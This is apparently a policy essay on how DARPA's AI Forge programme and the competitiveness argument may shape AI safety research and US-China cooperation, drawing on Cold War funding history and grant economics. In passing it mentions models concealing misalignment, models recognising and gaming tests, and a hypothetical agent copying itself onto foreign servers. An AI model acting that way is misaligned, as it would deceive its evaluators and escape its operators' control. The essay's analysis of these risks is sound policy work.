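*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a good document to compare this with. It is the latest version of a list of priorities for technical safety research, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. All the safety researchers' priorities in the table come from it except causal interpretability, which Bau and colleagues' NDIF project was meant to support.

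| | Safety researchers | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Experiments that change a model's activations to see what causes its behaviour | The same, on a larger scale and for people who operate AI systems |
| Shared | Detecting models that conceal misalignment | Containing agents whose learned goals differ from what their operators intend |
| Shared | Tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested | Tests that agents can't game by recognising them |
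| Shared | Checking the AI systems that supervise other AI systems | Checking automated explanations and AI judges |
| Reworded | Systems that meet the needs of the "user, developer, or society" | Systems that follow "operator intent" |
| Reworded | Monitoring agents and intervening while they run | The same, but "without degrading mission performance" |
| Reworded | Tracing harmful models that are circulating in public | Tracing the parts of a system before the government deploys it |
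| Missing from AI Forge | Safeguards that survive when people modify a model they have downloaded | |
| Missing from AI Forge | Measuring how much AI helps people make biological weapons | |
| Missing from AI Forge | Preventing sexual abuse images and harm to vulnerable users | |
| Missing from AI Forge | Helping society to recover from AI accidents and misuse | |

The shared problems include some that worry safety researchers most. DARPA tells applicants to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, and gives the agent's own goals as one reason, though an official could easily have defined AI control as keeping hackers out. It describes how a model can learn a goal that works in training but fails badly in a new situation, and it wants tests for deception. A researcher who feared losing control of AI could apply for this money without pretending to care about something else.

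Both documents also discuss models that recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such a test, whether a general or a regulator.

"Operator intent" is a bigger change. An AI system might tell border officers which travellers to question. The officers are the operators, and they want to find smugglers quickly. A system that helps them do so follows their intent even if it repeatedly picks out innocent people from one town. Under the broader definition, which includes society's needs, researchers would also have to ask whether the travellers could accept the system. AI Forge doesn't prevent researchers from asking this, but none of its fifteen problems requires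 it.

The condition about mission performance could also exclude useful work. Suppose a team invents a check that catches nearly every dangerous action but delays each action by two seconds. That delay might be acceptable at a bank but not in missile defence. DARPA accepts that there will be trade-offs. It suggests requiring advance approval only for the riskiest actions, and it wants operators to be able to pause an agent. But a team choosing between a fast, weaker check and a slow, stronger one would still have a good reason to work on the fast one.

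DARPA goes further in its challenge on models that keep learning after deployment. An enemy could gradually corrupt such a model by feeding it false data. DARPA has decided that the benefits of these models outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make them secure. A researcher who suspects that this can't be done, and wants to study whether armed forces should use the models at all, would be proposing a different project. This is the clearest example in the fifteen of a funder's purpose settling a question that researchers might have wanted to investigate.

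One DARPA challenge is partly about making AI more capable. DARPA wants to both advance and evaluate AI systems that carry out scientific research on computers. It also suggests using causal interpretability to extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data. Bau and colleagues made the same argument about knowledge to the White House. The Singapore group, by contrast, limited itself to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

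The missing subjects are weaker evidence of distortion than the changed wording. The Singapore Consensus was bound to include more subjects than AI Forge, because it tries to cover the whole field and AI Forge covers only three. Some of the gaps may not matter much. Bengio and colleagues think the science on sexual abuse images is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. The gap on downloadable models is harder to dismiss, because Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and people can remove their safeguards.

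The Singapore Consensus also does not show what researchers would do with unrestricted money. Singapore's government organised the meetings behind it, and its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Huawei. The first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on research agendas from AI companies, the British institute and NIST. The 2026 version also uses the adoption argument, calling doubts about the reliability and security of agents a leading obstacle to their use. The comparison is therefore between a defence agency's priorities and a compromise among many institutions, most with interests of their own.

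### New names and new instructions

The US government had already changed what it asked of safety researchers before AI Forge existed. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners, which included universities and companies. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected partners to contribute and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". It no longer asked for tools to label AI-generated content or trace its origin. It also asked one group of partners to develop tests that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

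The instructions show what officials wanted, but they probably had little direct effect on research. Partners joined under agreements that provide no government money, so a professor who studied fairness lost a collaborator but no grant. The institute also kept its tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities when it became CAISI in June.

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious risks such as crime and threats to national security, and said it would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute continued to support research on misalignment under its new name, launching the Alignment Project five months later.

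Research on bias and fairness lost official support in both the United States and Britain, while research on dangerous or disobedient models survived in both and grew in Britain. AI Forge follows a similar pattern. But the competitiveness argument may not have caused this shift. The Trump administration opposed work on fairness for political reasons and would probably have dropped it even if nobody had mentioned China. An advocate could argue that talking about leadership saved the other research.

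### Military money and American physics

The best-known argument that defence money changes science is a 1987 article on American physics by the historian Paul Forman. Much of his evidence is about where the money came from, and Kaiser (2020), another historian of physics, summarises it in a lecture at MIT. Spending on basic physics research, which was not aimed at particular devices, grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. By 1949, 96% of the money for basic physics at universities came from defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons. Congress created the National Science Foundation as a civilian alternative in 1950, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98%.

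Forman concluded that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy", a phrase Wang quotes in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*. On this view, physicists believed they were following their curiosity, but the military had made some kinds of research much easier to fund. Forman's main case was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Its researchers used techniques from wartime radar, and the armed forces wanted better radar and communications.

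Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, accepts that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but argues that physics flourished and became more diverse. The money supported electronics with obvious military uses and also particle physics, which had few. According to Wang, Kevles thought most physicists welcomed their role in national security, especially after the Korean War began.

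Wang's own case, a two-mile particle accelerator at Stanford, mostly supports Kevles. Stanford's physicists asked three government agencies to fund it in April 1957, at an estimated cost of $78 million plus $14 million a year to run. They justified it almost entirely by its value to particle physics. Six months later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower backed the accelerator in 1959 to show that America was determined to excel in science. The physicists had chosen the project before Sputnik, so the rivalry helped get it funded without changing its purpose.

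The rivalry still had some influence on what physicists built. In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission decided to build another large accelerator, near Chicago, to stay ahead of the Soviets in the energy its machines could reach. Higher energy was useful to physicists, and it was also easy to compare with a rival's. Interpretability has no equivalent measure yet. If officials wanted one, researchers might work on whatever raised the score.

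Neither historian's evidence settles whether defence funding changed what physicists studied. Forman shows that nearly all the money came from defence, but not what physicists would have studied without it. Kevles shows that physics was thriving, but a field can thrive and still change direction. Because 98% of the money came from one kind of funder, there are very few physicists with other funding to compare with.

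### What the navy didn't study

Oceanography provides better evidence because Naomi Oreskes found specific subjects that scientists neglected. In *Science on a Mission*, her 2021 book on US Navy funding, she follows several groups of oceanographers from the twentieth century onwards. In a review of the same title, the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge identify six kinds of influence in her cases. The most relevant to AI Forge are the choice of subjects, how scientists thought about them, and access to data.

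The navy needed to understand how sound travels underwater because submarines use sound to find targets and avoid detection. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a navy-funded research submarine, to look for giant squid, but sea life was a low priority, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*.

The neglect caused problems later, when oceanographers wanted to use what they had learned about sound to measure the temperature of the ocean, which would have helped them study climate change. The public worried that the noise would hurt whales and other marine mammals. There had been so little research that the scientists couldn't reassure anyone, and they had to study the animals first. A defence agency also has an obvious reason not to look hard for harm done by its own technology. Watkins and Ohnesorge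 point out that the lack of marine biology meant people knew less about the damage the navy's technology did to underwater life.

The navy's priorities also led to important discoveries. Sudden changes in water temperature interfered with sonar, so the navy paid oceanographers to study them. This drew attention to a part of the ocean that almost everyone had ignored, and helped lead to an influential theory of how deep water circulates. Work on the navy's problems also led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the sea floor. The navy's influence on what was studied counts as distortion under the definition used here, but few oceanographers would want to undo it.

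Secrecy harmed the science more directly. The navy classified data about the sea floor, which made it harder for geologists to evaluate the theory of plate tectonics. Scientists had to blur their maps before sharing them with colleagues who lacked security clearance.

AI Forge looks better than the navy in this respect. DARPA's request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes the work as fundamental research and states a preference for open-source licences. But DARPA promises only that participants will share results with one another, and it asks whether each university can handle classified work. It also expects to limit key staff to US citizens and permanent residents. Many graduate students in AI at American universities are foreign, so the programme could change who does the research even if it doesn't change what is studied.

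Some oceanographers don't accept Oreskes's account. They remember the Office of Naval Research, which gave out much of the money, as a generous funder that chose good scientists and left them alone. They say officials wrote the military justification themselves after deciding to pay for a project. They may well be right, in which case the navy rarely told anyone what to do. But it could still have shaped the field by giving more money to physical oceanographers than to marine biologists.

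Asking scientists whether a funder's purpose changed their work won't necessarily help. Oreskes thinks oceanographers more often played down real military motives afterwards than invented military uses to get money from the navy, despite the common story that they "painted their projects blue" in this way. Watkins and Ohnesorge see this as a serious problem for anyone who relies on scientists to explain their own motives. If AI Forge researchers say in ten years that the money never affected their choices, that will be weak evidence that it didn't.

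### The price of changing a scientist's mind

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to make scientists change subject. It uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which sometimes invites applications on a topic it chooses, such as a particular disease. Myers, an economist, looked at how closely each invitation matched scientists' earlier work, how much money NIH offered, and who applied. He also accounted for how many competitors scientists expected to face.

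Money influenced whether scientists applied, but much less than how close the topic was to their existing work. They mostly applied when it was very close. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

In a draft of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which he considered a small change in practice, took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply an original amount of about $333,000 a year.

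Imagine a professor who has $333,000 a year to study how language models store facts. DARPA would prefer her to study why military AI agents fail after hundreds of steps. Assume that Myers's estimate applies to AI and that each further standard deviation multiplies the price by four again. For a move of *d* standard deviations:

price per year = $333,000 × 4^*d*

Moving the researcher's work by half a standard deviation would cost about $667,000, while a move of one would cost $1.33 million and a move of two $5.33 million. AI Forge's first-round maximum of $1.5 million would pay for a move of about 1.1 standard deviations, or about 0.8 with the $1 million left after overheads. AI Forge could therefore persuade her to adjust her work, but probably not to take up a very different subject.

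The real price of getting AI researchers to change topic could be higher or lower. They can often do so without new laboratory equipment, so paying them to switch should cost less than paying biologists. But an AI Forge award lasts only a year, and few professors would reorganise a laboratory for one year's money. Applicants also have no guarantee of an award, so a professor might not bother to apply unless she already had a suitable project.

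If this is roughly right, most winners will be people who were already working on something similar, and the programme will cause little distortion among established professors who have other grants. It could have much more influence on two other groups:

- *Professors who lose their other funding.* Myers's price assumes that a scientist can stay put. If our professor's $333,000 disappears, she is choosing between DARPA's subject and no money, and a much smaller award might move her. The proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation could therefore cause more distortion than AI Forge's own budget.
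- *Students.* Someone starting a doctorate has no old subject to give up. Kaiser found that after the war the number of new physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number in all fields combined, and later fell more sharply than in any other field. Money can change a discipline by bringing in new people even if it never changes an established scientist's mind.

The length of a grant may affect research as much as its subject. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a national sample of American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not other respondents, more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made respondents care less about speed. The survey didn't observe actual behavior, but its results still suggest that one-year awards are a poor match for the "high-risk,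 high-reward" research that DARPA wants, since a tenured professor with 12 months to produce a demonstration has good reason to choose a project that already partly works.

### The case that no harm is done

Government funding meant for practical ends has often produced basic science. In the early 1960s, the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers led to nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light changes the materials it passes through, according to research described in Physics Today's *Cold War science*. In the 1950s, the Office of Naval Research spent half its research funding on nonmilitary work, mostly at universities. A project on AI agents in military logistics could similarly teach researchers something about AI agents in general.

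Targeted money may also attract more productive scientists. Myers found that those who pursued NIH's chosen topics may have been productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. If so, the public can choose the subject without necessarily getting less science.

Other funders have purposes too. AI companies pay for research that improves or protects their own models. Open Philanthropy cared most about catastrophic risks, which led it to neglect other problems. A professor who turns down DARPA's money is more likely to adopt another funder's priorities than to gain complete freedom. DARPA may even correct an existing bias, since it chose problems it thought companies were neglecting.

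This defence works well as long as there are several funders. Someone whose idea DARPA dislikes can apply to the British institute or to a private donor. American physicists in 1954 had very few alternatives. The examples of useful discoveries are also somewhat one-sided. People remember the laser and the hydrothermal vents, but nobody can list the discoveries scientists missed while working on something else. The missing research on marine mammals was noticed only because oceanographers happened to need it.

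AI Forge probably does little harm at its present size, especially since safety researchers had already chosen many of its research problems. The topics most at risk of neglect are those that no large customer wants to pay for. Banks and armies will both pay to find out why an agent failed, but neither has much reason to pay for research on people harmed by a system that worked as its operator wanted.

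### Data that would settle it

To measure the distortion, DARPA and the National Science Foundation could ask each team, before publishing a new set of problems, for a one-page plan of what it would do with $1.5 million and no conditions. An independent group would have to keep the plans sealed until after the awards, so that nobody wrote one to please the council. Comparing a team's plan with its later proposal would show how far the call had changed what the team wanted to do.

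The agencies would also need to know how research changed after the money arrived. It would be most useful to compare teams that only just won with teams that only just lost, since they should be similar in ability and interests. Judges who didn't know which teams had won could sort the teams' papers by subject, covering the two years before the award and the three years after it. Suppose that work on the needs of military operators rose from 20% to 50% of the winners' papers, and from 20% to 25% of the losers'. The award would then account for about 25 of the 30 percentage points the winners' share rose. The judges should also record which subjects shrank, because harm would show up there.

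Losing teams don't have unrestricted money either, since most will find another funder with its own preferences. A donor could solve this by randomly choosing some of the teams that narrowly lost and giving them the same amount with no conditions. Ten grants would cost $15 million. A cheaper study would compare the proposals that the same team sends to AI Forge, the Alignment Project and the National Science Foundation in a single year. That would show changes in what teams offer to do, though not in what they do.

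AI Forge alone will probably make too few awards for firm conclusions. Combining it with the Alignment Project's first 60 grants would help, if both programs kept records of the teams they rejected. Outsiders can't reconstruct those records, because the National Science Foundation publishes summaries only of the projects it funds, and a team can't reliably recall its original plans after a year of working on a problem someone else chose.

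## What does the argument do to cooperation between rivals?

A government that pays for a safety method to get ahead of China has a reason to keep the method from China, whereas one that pays for the same method to prevent accidents has a reason to share it, because an AI agent that escapes its operators in Shanghai could do damage in Chicago. The competitiveness argument might therefore raise money for safety research but make the results harder to share. How much this matters depends on what a country gives up by sharing and how much danger it avoids.

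### When sharing pays

In this invented example, Country A discovers a training method that makes AI agents much less likely to escape their operators' control. Its rival, Country B, doesn't have the method. A's decision depends on four numbers:

- *p0* is the chance that B has a serious accident in the next five years without the method.
- *p1* is the chance that B has one with the method.
- *L* is what the accident would cost A.
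- *E* is the value of A's edge, meaning what A gains by being the only country with the method.

If A loses its whole edge by sharing, it should share when

(*p0* − *p1*) × *L* > *E*

Suppose *p0* is 10%, *p1* is 2% and *L* is $100 billion. Sharing saves A $8 billion on average, so A should share only if its edge is worth less than that. If officials expect keeping the method to bring in $5 billion of extra exports, sharing it leaves A $3 billion better off.

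Now suppose the researchers won their grant by promising that trusted AI would dominate the world market, and officials value the advantage at $20 billion. The method and the danger are the same as before, but on these figures A should keep the method secret. Secrecy is sensible if the promise was accurate, but if the researchers exaggerated, A has accepted a higher risk of an accident in return for sales it will never make.

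In practice, A might keep some of its advantage, and B might not become as safe as A hopes. The table shows how a few such changes affect the decision.

| Situation | Accident losses A avoids | Edge A gives up | Should A share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge worth $5 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Edge worth $20 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion | No |
| Edge worth $20 billion, but three-quarters of it comes from A's staff and reputation | $8 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
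| Edge worth $20 billion, but B would discover the method itself after a year | $1.6 billion | $4 billion | No |
| Edge worth $5 billion, but B feels safer and takes more risks, so *p1* is 6% | $4 billion | $5 billion | No |

The fourth row shows a weakness in a common argument for openness, that rivals will soon find out anyway. If they will, sharing has less of a downside but also less benefit, because B would have gone without the method for only one of the five years.

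Nobody knows the risks this precisely. Suppose experts think B's risk is equally likely to be 4% or 16%, and that the method would remove four-fifths of it in either case. The average saving is still $8 billion, so uncertainty alone doesn't change the decision of a government that cares only about averages, but disagreement about the risk can. If the edge is worth $10 billion, an official who believes the risk is 4% expects sharing to save $3.2 billion and will refuse, while one who believes it is 16% expects sharing to save $12.8 billion and will agree.

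This is a problem for the competitiveness argument because advocates use it mainly on officials who doubt that serious accidents are likely. Those officials already expect sharing to save little, and the argument makes them expect it to cost more. Someone who fears a catastrophe might put *L* a hundred times higher. Sharing would then save A an average of $800 billion, and hardly any amount of exports would justify secrecy.

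In his case for export controls, Amodei adds another kind of advantage, time to make powerful AI safe. But A would still have that time after sharing a method that didn't make B's models more capable.

The formula also leaves out B's own losses. If an accident would cost B $200 billion, the method saves B an average of $16 billion, and it may also help B sell more AI. If A's edge is worth $20 billion, A would lose $12 billion by giving the method away. But if B offered something worth $13 billion in return, such as a safety method of its own, both countries would be better off. A government persuaded by the sales pitch not to give the method away could therefore still gain by trading it. But knowledge is hard to trade, because B can't judge the method without seeing it and has less reason to pay after seeing it.

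### Safety knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one party can use it without leaving less for others, and if it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Street lighting is a standard example. A safety method meets the first condition, because an American laboratory can keep using it after a Chinese laboratory adopts it. It meets the second only after someone publishes it. But even while the method is secret, the protection it provides is hard to confine to one country, because people in China are also safer if American companies have fewer accidents.

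The case for sharing safety research is that an AI accident in one country could harm people in others. If a Chinese company's agents disabled a payment network or helped someone spread a disease, the damage wouldn't stop at the Chinese border. Keeping its best methods to itself protects a country only against its own companies' mistakes. Selling more AI than China would not protect Americans from a Chinese accident, and a rival that has fallen behind may take more risks to catch up. Each government also tends to spend too little on the research, because it considers only the accidents that would hurt its own citizens.

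Sharing also goes in both directions, since American companies can already use Chinese safety methods such as Aligner. If the United States treated its safety research as a national asset, China might do the same.

A much more dangerous rivalry provides a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. In terms of the formula, *L* was enormous. *E* was close to zero because a better lock didn't make a warhead more powerful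 and neither country was competing for customers on warhead safety.

Many AI safety methods are less like locks because they also improve a model's performance. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, and it is Rosenblatt's favourite example for the same reason. An advocate who says that alignment will make American AI much more capable gives officials their best reason not to share it, and can't then claim that sharing it has no downside.

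An advocate could reply that American companies were still ahead years after researchers published this technique. This suggests that a country can publish a valuable method and keep most of its lead, as in the third row of the table. But American companies also had far more computing power, so they might have stayed ahead whatever they published. A country whose lead depended on one method would risk more by publishing it.

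### What rivals could safely share

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers mostly at universities and think tanks, looked for kinds of safety research that rivals could work on together without much danger. They considered four risks:

1. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. It might help the rival catch up.
3. It might reveal secrets about other important technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
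4. It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They then applied these to four areas of research. They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluation, though they didn't think rivals should avoid the harder two altogether.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
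|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a country used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Agree in advance what inspectors may measure |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries write standards that favour their own companies | Keep to subjects that all sides already understand |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A rival uses it to build more capable AI | Start with general testing software |
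| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal secrets or ways to make models more capable | Start with less sensitive subjects, such as biased answers |

Verification means checking a claim someone has already made. Suppose two countries promise not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing. A verification method would let each confirm the other's figures, but it wouldn't help either build a better model. It would also be nearly useless to a country that kept it secret, because the rival would have no reason to trust the results. For this kind of research, *E* may even be negative.

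The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to compare ways of checking a treaty limit. Bucknall and colleagues report that this helped arms control progress. They also mention the Open Skies Treaty, which allows countries to fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the others can see.

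Comparable methods for AI are immature. Researchers have only early proposals for checking how a country uses its chips, and mathematical proofs of safety don't yet work for language models or complex agents. A rival that helps build a checking tool might also hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and rewarding people who find flaws in them.

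Evaluation is a harder case. A test measures what a model can do without directly improving it, but to find the most a model can do, testers look for ways to get better performance out of it. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Such a method makes models more capable as soon as someone uses it. A good test of weapons knowledge could also show a hostile developer whether a model was getting closer to being useful for weapons work.

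Alignment methods that change the model itself are harder to share with a rival without helping it compete than measurement and verification are. If a training technique makes agents more reliable, sharing it makes the rival's agents better products, and there may be no way to share the safety without the performance. A government that wants to cooperate with a rival while competing with it would therefore do well to start with measurement and verification.

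Bucknall and colleagues considered only the risks of sharing in each area and left the specific benefits to future work. In the formula, they estimated *E* but not how much the accident risk would fall. Cooperation in an area might be safe because it achieves little. For example, two governments could write a joint guide to practices that all their companies already follow, without preventing any accidents.

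They also didn't assess interpretability as a separate area. The closest they come is citing NDIF, Bau's project for studying the inside of large models, as an example of software for safety research, which they put under infrastructure, one of the two harder areas. Some of AI Forge's problems fit the easier areas better. For instance, recording where every part of an AI system came from is close to verification. But extracting new scientific concepts from a model is much closer to a capability a country would want to keep to itself.

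### AI Forge's sharing rules

DARPA tells universities that it intends AI Forge participants to share intellectual property with one another, "preferably under liberal open-source licensing". It gives the MIT License as an example and asks universities that can't accept a shared arrangement not to respond. The MIT License lets anyone copy and change software and sell the result, provided they keep the copyright notice. A Chinese company could download an AI Forge tool released under that license on the day it came out and build it into a product.

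Only American universities can take part in the programme, and DARPA expects to limit key staff to citizens and permanent residents. A Chinese professor could therefore use the programme's software but not help to write it.

These apparently contradictory rules make some sense if most of the edge comes from skill. An interpretability team's published code doesn't include the failed experiments or an experienced researcher's judgement about which results to trust. A government that keeps its researchers and gives away the code might keep most of *E*, and other countries would still get a tool that made their models safer.

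NSF describes the research as "precompetitive". This usually means that rival companies work together before any of them has a product to sell, then use the results to compete. American chip manufacturers tried this in 1987, when they formed a consortium called Sematech because they were losing ground to Japan. The defence department contributed about $100 million a year, and foreign companies couldn't join at first. Sematech's members cooperated to compete with another country. AI Forge has the same structure, but unlike Sematech, it plans to offer its results to foreign companies for free.

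DARPA prefers open licences but doesn't require them. It also asks universities whether they can do classified work or handle controlled unclassified information, which is material that isn't secret but is still restricted by the government. A team might therefore publish its results, share them only with other participants, or keep them within a restricted group. The notice contains no rule for choosing among these options. Sharing only with other participants is the worst option for safety abroad, because several American companies would get the method but nobody in China would.

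Deciding what to publish before the research begins would help. An official could sort each project by whether its likely result measures a model, verifies a claim or improves performance, and promise to publish the first two kinds unless they revealed a specific secret. This would also protect a team if a later official wanted to withhold its work because it had become commercially valuable.

The limits on staff may do harm that the licences can't offset. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner on American papers about AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Researchers who have worked together know whom to call when something goes wrong, and excluding foreign scientists from a new programme would leave fewer people with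 those contacts in the next generation.

### Who would cooperate with whom

Governments that trust each other already share some of the more sensitive work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the network ran a trial testing exercise using software that Britain and Singapore had each developed. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

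The network's new name describes the work its members can most easily agree on. A government that dislikes the word "safety" can still want to know what an AI model can do. Governments can also share evaluation work more easily with allies than with rivals, because an ally's gain in capability alarms them less. The network's progress is therefore weak evidence about what the United States and China could do together.

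China has an institution that might take part in such talks, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It was launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit where Vance mocked hand-wringing about safety. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents that its main job is to represent China abroad.

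CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations centred on Tsinghua University. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Singer and colleagues think some of these experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. They also think the government supports the association mainly to gain a voice in international discussions, and that it gives economic growth a higher priority.

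CnAISDA doesn't test AI models, although several of its members do, and its exact relationship with the Chinese government is unclear. Sharing a safety method reduces China's accident risk only if Chinese companies use it, but American scientists could explain a new safeguard to the association in detail and not know whether DeepSeek would ever hear of it. The American side also has a problem, because an official who wanted to share a method with China would have to work with CAISI, which has repeatedly changed its name and directors.

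In June 2025, Singer and colleagues listed other obstacles, including hawkish attitudes in the United States and China and the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities. They saw formal treaties as only one way for ideas about safety to spread. CnAISDA is an example of another, because Chinese experts adapted an idea from Britain and America to their own political system without any agreement that required it.

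### The agreements of 2026

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks under President Trump took longer to arrange. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry said he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

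Talk of a race made even this offer look suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had recently formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones. If both sides describe AI as a contest, proposing to reduce shared dangers can look like admitting that you are losing, which gives politicians another reason not to propose it.

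In Washington in September, Trump and Xi announced their first concrete results: agreements to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" and that Trump had called beating China the main thing that mattered in AI.

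The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words but gave the dialogue different names. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference probably has no practical importance yet, but it could matter if one side later argued that the dialogue covered only the most powerful systems.

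Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined US aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would combine two of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues studied. Rivals can agree on good testing procedures fairly easily, but exchanging the tests themselves could be much more sensitive.

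Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

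The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He insisted in an interview that this had "nothing to do with competition" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

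### Can competition and cooperation coexist?

The events of 2026 show that rival governments can compete over AI and still cooperate on safety, at least when cooperation requires them to give up little. The United States restricted China's access to chips and agreed to talk with China about AI accidents in the same season. This counts against the strongest version of the worry about race language, that governments that see AI as a contest won't cooperate at all.

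But the publicly known agreements don't require either country to give the other a safety method. A telephone line has almost no commercial value, and a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions doesn't help anyone sell chatbots. *E* in the formula was close to zero, so even an official who thought accidents very unlikely had little reason to object. Sharing a method that made agents both safer and more useful would be a harder test, and there is no sign that either government has offered one.

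Some evidence also suggests that the desire for leadership limited the agreements. The Straits Times reported that at the September summit Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Critics fear this reasoning, but Trump had made dominance his official policy before safety researchers wrote to him about it, so his reluctance doesn't show that their argument did any harm. The argument may even have helped a little, since an official who already believes reliable AI is good for American business has less reason to see every discussion of safety as a threat.

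### What the agreements leave out

The military understanding is the vaguest of the three. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. In his television interview, Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". If a ship's defences shot down an incoming missile before a sailor could react, that would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The 2024 agreement was narrower, but its scope was much clearer.

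The incident channel has similar gaps. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or how much each side would have to reveal. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Suppose, for example, that a Chinese delivery company's AI agent copies itself onto rented servers in Virginia on a Friday night. The company's engineers notice and think they can remove the copies by Monday. A useful agreement would answer at least these questions:

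- Does the company have to tell the Chinese government, and how soon?
- Is this serious enough for Beijing to alert Washington, or must someone suffer harm first?
- How much does China have to reveal about the model and the fault?
- May American officials warn the public, or use the information to keep the company out of the American market?

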